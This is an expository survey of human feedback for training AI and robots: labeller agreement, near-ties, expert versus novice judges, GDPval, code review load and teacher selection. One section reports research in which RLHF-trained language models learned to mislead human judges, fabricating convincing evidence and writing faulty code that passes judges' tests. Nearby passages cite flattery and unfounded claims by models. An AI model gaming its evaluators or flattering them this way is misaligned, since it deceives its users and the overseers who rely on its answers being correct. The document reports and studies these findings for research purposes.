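Unlike a comparison between two bad attempts, a correction tells the learner what to do instead. The exoskeleton program that Tucker and colleagues developed lets the wearer ask for a longer or shorter step, so she can suggest an improvement to a gait even if she can't perform the whole gait herself. Adding these suggestions to comparisons always helped in simulations, but the simulated suggestions came from the true reward. A real wearer may know that something feels wrong without knowing which setting to change.

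Mehta and Losey's participants demonstrated the whole motion again when the robot's attempt was too poor to correct. People may also start over like this when they can't tell where a correction should end.

Ajanović, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²*, studied this with the supermarket task. The robot has to lift a carton from a box, put it down on a table, grip it from the side and place it on a shelf. Sixteen people taught the task both in one continuous motion and in parts they chose themselves. With either method, they could take hold of the arm and correct it while it repeated what it had learned.

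When people had taught the task in one go, many who started correcting the robot kept guiding it until the end, so the correction took almost as long as a new demonstration. Those who had divided the task into parts could keep the ones that worked and redo only the one that failed. People reported less time pressure when teaching in parts (p = 0.03) but more physical demand (p = 0.01).

Ten people got better results when they taught the task in parts, five did better teaching it in one go, and one did equally well with both methods. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 30% of the time, and the average scores didn't differ clearly either (p = 0.98). People's preferences didn't match their results, so letting them choose a method wouldn't necessarily improve what the robot learns. But dividing the task seems to confine corrections to a smaller part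 of it, which matters most when a long task goes wrong near the end.

People can also give corrections during ordinary use. Bıyık describes methods that learn from when a person steps in and from when she leaves the robot alone. This takes her little extra effort if she would have been watching anyway. But her leaving the robot alone is evidence that it is doing well only if she would have noticed a mistake, so corrections have the same limits as comparisons when results are long, technical or deceptive. A mathematician who can find one faulty step in a proof may be able to repair it, even if she could never have written the proof herself.

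## Judging between two strong model outputs

A company asks two language models for a cash-flow forecast, and its accountant has to say which is better. The choice may be hard because the two spreadsheets are about equally good, in which case a wrong answer does little harm. It may also be hard because one spreadsheet contains a formula that skips December, which she would notice only if she opened the cell. If she misses the error and picks that spreadsheet, the company may run short of cash, and a model trained on her answer will learn to produce more spreadsheets like it.

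A nearly even split among judges can mean that the two outputs are about equally good or that most judges missed a real difference. Suppose 4% of accountants would spot the faulty formula in one of two spreadsheets and the rest would pick at random. Then 52% would choose the correct spreadsheet, but two forecasts that differ only trivially might produce the same split. One way to tell the cases apart is to give a few judges far more time. If they stay evenly split, the outputs are probably about equal, but if most of them move to the same side, the hurried judges were missing something.

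### Settling a near-tie

Suppose many people compare the same two outputs, and the organiser wants a 95% confidence interval that excludes an even split. The number of comparisons needed is about

n = 0.96 / d²

where d is the distance between the share who prefer the better output and 50%. For a 70% preference, d is 0.2 and n is 24.

| Share preferring the better output | Comparisons needed | Comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting it | Gap in reward if β = 1 |
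|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24 | 47 | 0.85 |
| 55% | 384 | 780 | 0.20 |
| 52% | 2,400 | 4,900 | 0.08 |

The second column assumes that the share in the sample equals the true share. About half of all samples will have a smaller share, so an organiser who wants a good chance of detecting the preference needs roughly twice as many comparisons. Annotators spent 419 seconds per pair on long chatbot replies. At that rate, 24 comparisons take just under three hours and 2,400 take about 280 hours.

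When the preference for the better output falls from 70% to 52%, finding out which output is better takes 100 times as much work, while the gap in reward shrinks to about a tenth. That work is rarely worthwhile for a single pair of outputs. It can be worthwhile when the organiser is choosing between two models, because a small advantage recurs every time someone uses the better one. As training data, near-ties provide little information for the work involved, since an answer that is right 52% of the time carries about 0.001 bits.

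### How often labellers agree

Near-ties are common in preference collection because both outputs often come from the same model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement even between labellers who understood the task in the same way. The researchers' choices matched those of hired labellers 38% of the time for sentiment and 46% for summaries, where guessing would give 25%.

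Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from one trained model. Taking the most common answer of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, for three times the work.

OpenAI reported similar figures for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without the first group's screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

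Agreement was much the same in later collections. In *HREF* (2024), it ranged from about 60% to 74% across 11 kinds of task. In *RMB* (2024), annotators agreed 70% of the time about which reply was more helpful and 86% of the time about which was less harmful.

If every pair had a right answer and labellers made independent mistakes, 73% agreement could mean that each was right about 84% of the time, which is accurate enough for a learner to average out the errors. But labellers would also agree 73% of the time if a hidden error misled most of them in the same direction and each was right only 16% of the time.

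### An hour for each comparison

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected much more demanding comparisons for OpenAI. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, turned their own work into tasks for models. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with an expert's without being told which was which.

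Each comparison took over an hour on average. The first time a grader judged a given task, it took 109 minutes, while doing the task would have taken an estimated 404 minutes. Two graders of the same work agreed 70.8% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Labellers agree about as often on much shorter texts, although the figures are only roughly comparable because ties were treated differently.

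For each model, the researchers collected nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 in all. Even at one hour each, evaluating one model would take almost a full working year of expert time.

An expert could make about 3.7 first-time comparisons in the time it takes to do one task. If 70.8% agreement means that each expert is right about 82% of the time, the 3.7 comparisons provide about 1.2 bits of information in total. A model can probably learn more than that from a finished legal brief or engineering drawing, unless it can already produce one as good. Graders judged that the best model tested in 2025 matched or beat the human expert 47.6% of the time.

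Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other experts to re-examine work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's. The experts most often rated it acceptable but weaker, and in 23% of ratings they judged it better than the human's. But in about 29% they judged it bad or catastrophic. Roughly 3% of ratings were catastrophic, a category that included errors such as a wrong diagnosis. An agreement rate gives misjudging such outputs the same weight as misjudging a near-tie, though the consequences are very different.

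Appearance may also have influenced the graders. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and excelled at formatting and layout, while GPT-5 excelled at accuracy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), the advantage from formatting disappears when the work is plain text. This shows that a visible strength can outweigh one that takes longer to check, though the graders weren't necessarily fooled, since layout is a legitimate part of professional work.

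The researchers also built an automated grader on GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, about five points less than they agreed with each other, and it did worse on the work of OpenAI's own stronger models. The experts agreed most, both with the grader and with each other, on the work of weak models, which is easier to tell apart from an expert's. Judging therefore gets harder as models improve. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* already describes GDPval as the closest to saturation of three economic value benchmarks.

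Newer work relies more on automated graders. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a language model to judge GDPval tasks. In a check, three judge models gave the same verdict 72% to 77% of the time, but they could share blind spots. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) found that automated scores were within ten percentage points of human scores in 40% of cases, close to the low rate of 46.7% for pairs of human graders.

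### Twice as much code per reviewer

Code review shows what happens when models produce work faster than people can judge it. A reviewer checks a colleague's proposed change before it goes into the product. The reviewer gives a yes/no verdict on real work, so code review doesn't measure preference labelling, but it requires the same careful attention.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many proposed changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes.

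| Share of changes receiving | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers could apparently review only a fairly fixed amount carefully, and they approved the rest. If a company used these approvals as training labels, it would have more labels but less scrutiny behind each one.

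The share of changes the company had to undo didn't rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects and that the company was unusually well placed to adopt AI.

Clear prose is also becoming a less useful shortcut for busy reviewers. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers of academic papers used to treat it as a sign of clear thought, but should now mostly ignore the writing because AI can supply competent prose for any paper.

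### More approval without more correct answers

Training a model on human approval could make its errors even harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking people to judge whether a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct, before and after the model had this training.

For reading questions, judges had three minutes to work with a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 16 minutes to read in full. For programs, they had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The researchers trained the question-answering model once with a reward learned from general chatbot preferences and once with a reward learned from judgements of similar answers.

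| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless. The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence, and the trained programming model's faulty programs could pass every test a judge wrote. With the task-specific reward, the judges were wrong more than half the time, so further training on their verdicts would favour wrong answers.

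A later critique in ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, questions how far these results apply to ordinary training. Based on an examination of the code, it reports that the software cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The program that assigned rewards didn't see the passage at all. The question-answering model therefore had little opportunity to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to give answers that sounded correct.

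The critics reran the version with the general reward, using a newer model, full passages and some smaller fixes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original setup. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little. The misleading pattern didn't return either, so the shortened passages alone can't explain it. The critics tested only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human study.

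Wen and colleagues stand by their claim in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say many companies also have to shorten texts during training. They withheld the passage from the reward program to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source.

The human results are still good evidence that training can produce errors that people miss, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens in well-run training. Wen and colleagues' own control experiment, in which models trained on true correctness gave more correct answers and misled people far less often, fits the critique. In both cases, training went better when the reward reflected what made an answer right.

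Other work suggests the risk isn't limited to this experiment. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF made a small model more likely to make unfounded positive claims, especially when it hadn't been given the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, as well as evidence that human judges tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

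### More time and better judges

With more time, judges can find differences they would otherwise miss. The answer key for the reading questions came from people without a time limit, so the passages did contain what the hurried judges missed. Allowing 16 minutes instead of three would make each judgement take more than five times as long, and the 16 minutes don't include time to think. But more time won't settle a difference in taste. The GDPval graders spent over an hour per comparison and still often disagreed.

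Experts know where to look for errors, but their time is scarce and expensive. They may have judged better than ordinary labellers despite a similar agreement rate, because the ordinary labellers might have agreed on wrong answers for the same tasks. To find out, researchers would have to plant known errors in professional work and see who catches them.

### Splitting the work into checks

An organiser can ask raters whether a spreadsheet's total includes December instead of asking which spreadsheet is better. In *MKA* (2026), human raters gave pass/fail verdicts on individual criteria for professional work. They agreed with each other 99.8% of the time, on the same kind of measure used in GDPval, and an automated grader agreed with them 96.2% of the time. Such high agreement is unsurprising because the criteria covered objective facts, such as computed values and required fields.

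Splitting the judgement this way moves much of the human work to writing the criteria. In *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), professionals wrote 791 criteria for 70 spreadsheet tasks, about 11 each, and a language model applied them. The same criteria were used for all 20 model configurations tested, so they only had to be written once. Even the best configuration met every criterion in only 38.3% of attempts, so such lists can still catch plenty of errors in strong models' work.

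But a training campaign with thousands of different requests would need a new list for many of them, and no list will catch an error that its writer didn't anticipate. People still have to decide how much each criterion matters. In *RMB*, annotators picked the five most important features for each request before making an overall choice, yet they agreed on helpfulness only 70% of the time.

### Critiques written by models

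A model can also point out possible errors for a person to check. Most of the recent evidence comes from academic peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. When AI reviewers raised a point that the human reviewers hadn't, it was correct 81.8% of the time. But a panel of three AI reviewers matched only 46.3% of the human panel's specific criticisms.

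Nearly one in five of the additional points was therefore wrong, and someone has to work out which. A critique still seems likely to save time when it leads the judge straight to a faulty formula, but these figures don't show how much. The judge also has to look for errors that the model missed. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at a major AI conference in which 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4% said the reviews overlooked points that a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their assessment of a paper.

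### Tests and proofs

For some tasks, a program can check the result without human judgement. Software can run tests on new code, and a proof assistant can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Once the check exists, applying it to another output takes almost no human time, so an organiser can use it on thousands.

People still have to make sure that the check measures the right thing. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, programs were rewarded in training for passing the two easiest tests for a problem. Training on the full sets, which averaged 34 tests, produced more correct programs but required someone to write the additional tests.

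Extra tests can also introduce mistakes. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped using a popular set of programming problems. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. A learner trained on those tests would be penalised for good work, however many times it tried.

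A proof assistant checks a proof's reasoning much more thoroughly than a handful of tests can check a program. But it also accepts a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what she intended. Reading one statement is usually much less work than checking a long proof. A program can confirm that the formulas in the accountant's forecast include every month, but the accountant still has to decide whether the sales assumptions are plausible.

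## Studies of expert and novice feedback

Giving feedback draws on the abilities to do the task, to recognise a better result, and to say what is wrong. A person can have some of these abilities without the others. A football coach with bad knees may be able to explain a free kick but no longer take one. Her best player may take free kicks well without knowing how he does it. A spectator who can do neither can still see which of two shots was better.

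| Feedback | Doing the task | Recognising a better result | Saying what is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Essential | Helps her discard bad attempts | Not needed |
| Comparison or rating | Not needed | Essential | Not needed |
| Correction | Essential for the part she changes | Essential | Essential, though not in words |
| Explanation | Not needed | Essential | Essential, in words |

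If this is right, beginners should lag behind experts most in demonstrations and least in comparisons, as long as a good result is easy to recognise. Someone like the coach should give explanations. But if beginners can't recognise a good result, switching them to comparisons won't help.

### Beginners teaching robots

In *Benchmark for Skill Learning from Demonstration*, Rana, Chen and colleagues (2019) had nine people guide a robot arm by hand through four tasks, such as closing the lid of a box and drawing an S on a whiteboard. Three had never worked with a robot, three had worked with robots but never taught one by hand, and three had taught robots this way before. The researchers trained four learning programs on each person's demonstrations. Mechanical Turk workers then watched 720 videos of the results and rated how efficiently and safely the robot did each task.

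Robots taught by the most experienced group scored higher than those taught by complete beginners (p < 0.05), and the pattern was similar for all four programs. The middle group didn't differ clearly from either. Rana and colleagues suggest that general knowledge of robots may matter more than practice at guiding an arm, but groups of three are too small to rule out a real difference.

The raters hadn't taught the robot, but their ratings still reflected the difference. When choosing from a short list of faults, they also marked the beginners' robots as inefficient more often. This fits the prediction, at least for tasks where anyone can see whether the robot succeeded, such as shutting a lid.

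The beginners could check their own work too. They saw a picture of each recorded path and could repeat a demonstration until they were satisfied. Their demonstrations still produced worse robots, so a demonstration that a program can learn from seems harder to recognise than a robot that does the task well.

There is less evidence on corrections. In *Learning to Pick at Non-Zero-Velocity from Interactive Demonstrations* (2021), ten people taught a robot to pick up an object without stopping. They generally couldn't demonstrate this at speed, or weren't comfortable doing so. When they demonstrated at their own pace and then corrected the robot, they taught the task in 5.4 minutes on average, with 19 rounds of correction, or about 17 seconds per round. This suggests that people can correct a motion they can't perform, but the researchers didn't report a comparison with trained users. *BlenDAgger*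 (2026) compared two ways of correcting a robot and left its one highly experienced participant out of the analysis. So neither study shows how much better an expert would be at correcting.

### How many novices match one expert

When beginners can recognise a good answer more often than not, an organiser can combine their votes. If three judges are each right with probability p and make independent mistakes, their majority is right with probability

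p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If judges are each right 70% of the time (p = 0.7) and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84%, and a majority of seven 87%. It takes nine such judges to match an expert who is right 90% of the time.

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tested pooling with real people by paying workers on Mechanical Turk to redo five language tasks that experts had already labelled. In one task, workers scored 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. On average, the combined scores of four workers agreed with the experts as well as one expert's scores did.

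The number of workers needed to match one expert varied widely around that average. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise took nine. Ten workers together did better than one expert on everything except fear, where they fell slightly short. Matching one expert is a modest target, though, because the experts often disagreed with each other.

The researchers paid novices $2 for 7,000 scores, which is equivalent to 875 expert scores per dollar if four novices do the work of one expert. At that ratio, pooling novices' scores saves money only when an expert charges more than four times as much per score as a novice, and it saves human time only when each novice is more than four times as fast as the expert.

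A learner may not need to pool votes. Snow and colleagues also trained programs to predict the emotions in new headlines. For five of the seven scores, including fear, a program trained on one worker's label per headline did better than one trained on a single expert's labels. They suggest this is because a single set of cheap labels often comes from several workers, whose biases partly cancel, while one expert's bias affects every headline.

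Spreading labels across different pairs also yields more information. A yes/no answer from a novice who is right 70% of the time carries 0.12 bits, and one from an expert who is right 90% of the time carries 0.53. Nine novices judging the same pair can together produce one answer as reliable as the expert's, but if they judge nine different pairs, their answers carry about 1.07 bits in total, twice as much as the expert's answer.

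### When novices make the same mistake

These calculations assume that judges err independently. Suppose instead that a fifth of the questions contain a trap, such as a confident answer with a subtle error, and that each judge is right 30% of the time on those questions and 80% of the time on the rest. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall.

| Judges | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, with traps | Majority right on the traps |
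|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% | 22% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% | 16% |
| 7 | 87% | 80% | 13% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% | 0% |

When some questions are traps that most judges get wrong, hiring more judges soon stops helping overall and makes the verdicts on those questions worse. It also makes the wrong verdicts look more certain, because a large majority supports them.

Real crowds share biases. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. If they scored every message too high by the same amount, asking them to compare messages instead would remove the bias. But the researchers suggest that people who can't write a highly empathic message may also fail to recognise one. In that case, comparisons wouldn't help.

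Experts and novices differ even more in their judgements of fiction. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compare passages by people and by AI. When the AI worked from instructions and examples in its prompt, the trained readers preferred the human writing by about eight to one, while the general readers preferred the AI's. The general readers also barely agreed with each other about writing quality, with a kappa of 0.08 against 0.41 for the trained readers (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

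Pooling lay judgements doesn't close the gap between experts and novices. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) found that majorities of expert judges preferred the human passage in 82.7% of comparisons, while majorities of lay judges did so in 44%. A larger crowd would probably have confirmed the lay answer rather than the experts', much as with crowd workers and professionals in translation. After the researchers trained the AI on particular authors' books, both groups preferred its writing, and the gap between them shrank from 38.7 points to 6.7. The researchers suggest that this training had removed the clichés and awkward phrases by which experts recognised AI writing. After such training, paying for experts would add much less information, although the task looks the same.

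The general readers were not obviously wrong, since a preference for plain sentences may just be a matter of taste. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found two main types of reader, one made up largely of lay readers who value readable prose and varied vocabulary. A publisher who wants to please such readers should ask them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes a different aim, in which annotators provide evidence about something they can get right or wrong. An organiser with that aim, such as one collecting judgements about medical doses, should choose annotators for their expertise.

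Crowds can also come close to expert judgement on specialised material. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 items from a German study of hate speech on TikTok without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those with unanimous labels. An organiser could therefore save money by accepting unanimous labels and sending the expert only the items that split the crowd. This is safe only if crowd members rarely all make the same mistake, so the organiser also has to send the expert some unanimous items to check.

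*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of ways to measure agreement, warns that a uniform group of experts may agree strongly because its members share biases.

### Finding out who is reliable

Self-reported expertise can be a poor guide to skill. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who called themselves experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't. Local student annotators reached 80.8%. The researchers suspect that the recruitment website's question about "English language" expertise didn't make clear that it meant linguistics.

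Snow and colleagues instead measured each worker's accuracy on examples that experts had labelled, then gave the better workers more weight. In the simplest version of this method, a worker who is right with probability a gets a vote of weight

log [a / (1 − a)]

Under this weighting, a worker who is right 90% of the time counts 2.6 times as much as one who is right 70% of the time, and a worker who guesses gets no weight. A fuller version, which also tracked each worker's bias towards particular answers, raised accuracy by about four percentage points on one task and three on another.

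Weighting votes makes better use of answers the organiser has already paid for, but a learner could save more by choosing whom to ask. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, simulated four teachers, each reliable about a different part of a task. When the learner always asked the most reliable teacher for each question, a simulated walker's final score rose from 259 to 890. In a pole-balancing task, the score rose from 396 to 756, but that gain could be due to chance because each method was run only five times and the results varied widely between runs.

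Some questions in the simulation also suited no teacher, because neither teacher could reliably compare two clips that fell within different teachers' fields. Choosing pairs from within one field helped in the walking task, but it hurt in the balancing task unless the learner also favoured pairs it was unsure about. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that real people's expertise is hidden, so a learner can't look up the best person to ask.

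The most reliable teacher isn't always the most informative. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that Boltzmann errors are more frequent when two options are closer in value, so the error rate reveals how close they are. But a single answer reveals very little about this. If the learner knows that the mug's owner prefers the left route but not whether it is worth one extra point to her or two, an answer from a judge with β = 1 provides only about 0.026 bits.

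A judge's mistakes reveal how much better one option is than another only if the judge makes more of them when the options are close. Someone who clicks the wrong button one time in ten, whatever the options, reveals nothing about the size of the gap. It would probably be quicker to ask a reliable judge how much better one option is.

In one simulation, a learner chose among 21 teachers to learn which restaurants people like. Each teacher's reliability, β, was known and lay between 0 and 4. Choosing the teacher with the highest expected benefit worked better than always choosing the one with the highest β. The learner began with highly reliable teachers to learn which features were good or bad, then moved to less reliable ones to learn how much each feature mattered. But the restaurants often differed by 20 points or more, a gap at which even a teacher with β = 0.2 picks the better one 98%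 of the time. Real novices make far more mistakes than that, so the simulation provides little reason to prefer them.

### When teachers charge different prices

Barnett and colleagues did not include prices. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) gives each teacher a fee as well as a β. At every step, the learner either acts on its current information or pays a teacher to compare two options. It plans several steps ahead, so it queries a teacher only when the answer is likely to improve its later choices by more than the fee.

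The researchers first tried this on a simulated program that recommends research papers to a student. The program could ask any of three professors, whose β values were 0, 0.01 and 50, and the only penalty for asking was that it couldn't recommend a paper that day. It did much better when it could choose the professor than when it got one at random. It also did better than programs that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped, but those programs had to ask the professor with β = 0.01. With the relevance scores in the example, that professor would pick the better kind of paper at most 52% of the time, so this comparison is little evidence of the value of planning.

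In a second simulation, the "teachers" were COVID-19 tests that differed in price and accuracy. A program that never paid for a test earned slightly more on average but never learned which vaccine worked best. The planning program learned this and also reduced infections.

In these three papers, all the results on choosing whom to ask come from simulations. They show that choosing well could help if the learner has a fairly accurate estimate of each person's reliability, but they don't show how often it would choose well among real experts and crowd workers.

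For a single yes/no question, a rough way to choose between an expert and a novice is to compare how many bits of information each provides per dollar. The table shows how much more an expert who is right 90% of the time can charge per answer before a novice becomes better value.

| Novice is right | Bits per novice answer | Highest worthwhile expert price, as a multiple of the novice's |
|---|---|---|
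| 80% | 0.28 | 1.9 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 4.5 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 18 |
| 55% | 0.007 | 73 |
| 50% | 0 | No limit |

The expert's value therefore depends mostly on how badly novices do. When the material is easy, even a modest difference in pay makes a group of novices better value, but when novices can barely judge the material, an expert can be cheaper at almost any rate of pay. The calculation assumes independent errors, so it overestimates the group's accuracy when novices share a misconception.

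*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports the cost of preference labels used to train models that score chatbot replies. Fewer than 20 trained annotators spent between 10 seconds and five minutes on each pair of replies, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. Some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay. The annotators were not specialists in law or medicine, so the figures are little guide to expert pay, for which published rates are much harder to find.

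The professionals in GDPval took over an hour per comparison. At a hypothetical $60 an hour, each comparison would cost as much as 86 to 600 of the Skywork pairs. According to the table, paying that much could be worthwhile only if novices were close to guessing. But the Skywork price is for material that takes minutes to judge, and paying a novice to work through a legal brief properly would cost far more than 70 cents.

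### Practice as a cost

Novices improve with practice, so their later work can make up for the time they spend practising. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (Zhu, Sun and Howard, 2024) measured this in two experiments, one with a simulated robot arm and one with a real arm. Each experiment had 32 participants with no professional experience of robots. They taught the arm to move to a target by showing, from several positions, which way it should go and how strongly. During eight rounds of practice, half of them also saw arrows that compared each of their demonstrations with the ideal one.

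By the last round, the guided group's teaching error had fallen by 69% with the simulated arm and 88% with the real one. When the arrows disappeared, the error with the simulated arm was still 51% below its starting level. The improvement carried over to a second skill they hadn't practised, where the error fell by 50% with the simulated arm and 77% with the real one. But the tests came at the end of the same experiment, so they don't show whether the improvement would last for weeks.

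The unguided group practised just as much but did not improve steadily, even though they watched the robot repeat what it had learned. They could see that it was going wrong but could not work out what was wrong with their teaching. Most changed only the direction of their demonstrations, not the strength.

The arrows require a task for which the program already has the ideal demonstration, and such a task doesn't need a human teacher. Their value is in preparing people to teach tasks for which the program has no such demonstration, so the improvement on the second skill is the most useful result.

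In an invented example, a beginner is teaching a robot, and each comparison takes her 15 seconds. A demonstration takes her two minutes and teaches the robot as much as four comparisons, which she could make in one minute. After 20 minutes of guided practice, a demonstration takes her one minute and teaches as much as eight comparisons, which would take two. Each demonstration then saves her a minute over making comparisons, so she recovers the practice time after 20 demonstrations. If the job needs less feedback than 160 comparisons would provide, she would finish sooner by skipping the practice and only making comparisons.

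The best kind of feedback can therefore change within one project. If the robot has to be useful on the first day, a beginner might start with comparisons and switch to demonstrations once she has practised. Bıyık and colleagues derived the opposite order, but their proof assumes that her demonstrations would be the same whenever she gave them. A learner with a separate β for each kind of feedback should measure β again as she improves. Otherwise, it will give too much weight to her early demonstrations or too little to her later ones.

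Better equipment can shorten the practice people need to give demonstrations. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), 12 students practised three ways of demonstrating until they felt confident. They needed less time to practise guiding the arm by hand than controlling it remotely (p = 0.038). *Counting on Consensus* cites evidence that novice annotators also label more consistently with feedback, well-chosen examples and repetition. Whether a beginner should switch from labelling to demonstrating therefore depends on which skill she improves faster.

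A search found no studies in which both experts and beginners gave several kinds of feedback on the same task. *How to Train Your Robots?* comes closest, since half of its participants called themselves experts at training robots, but everyone gave only demonstrations. The prediction that beginners lag experts least when giving comparisons therefore rests on separate studies with different tasks and definitions of an expert. Researchers could test it directly by having both groups give demonstrations, comparisons and corrections on one task, then repeating the session after the beginners had practised.
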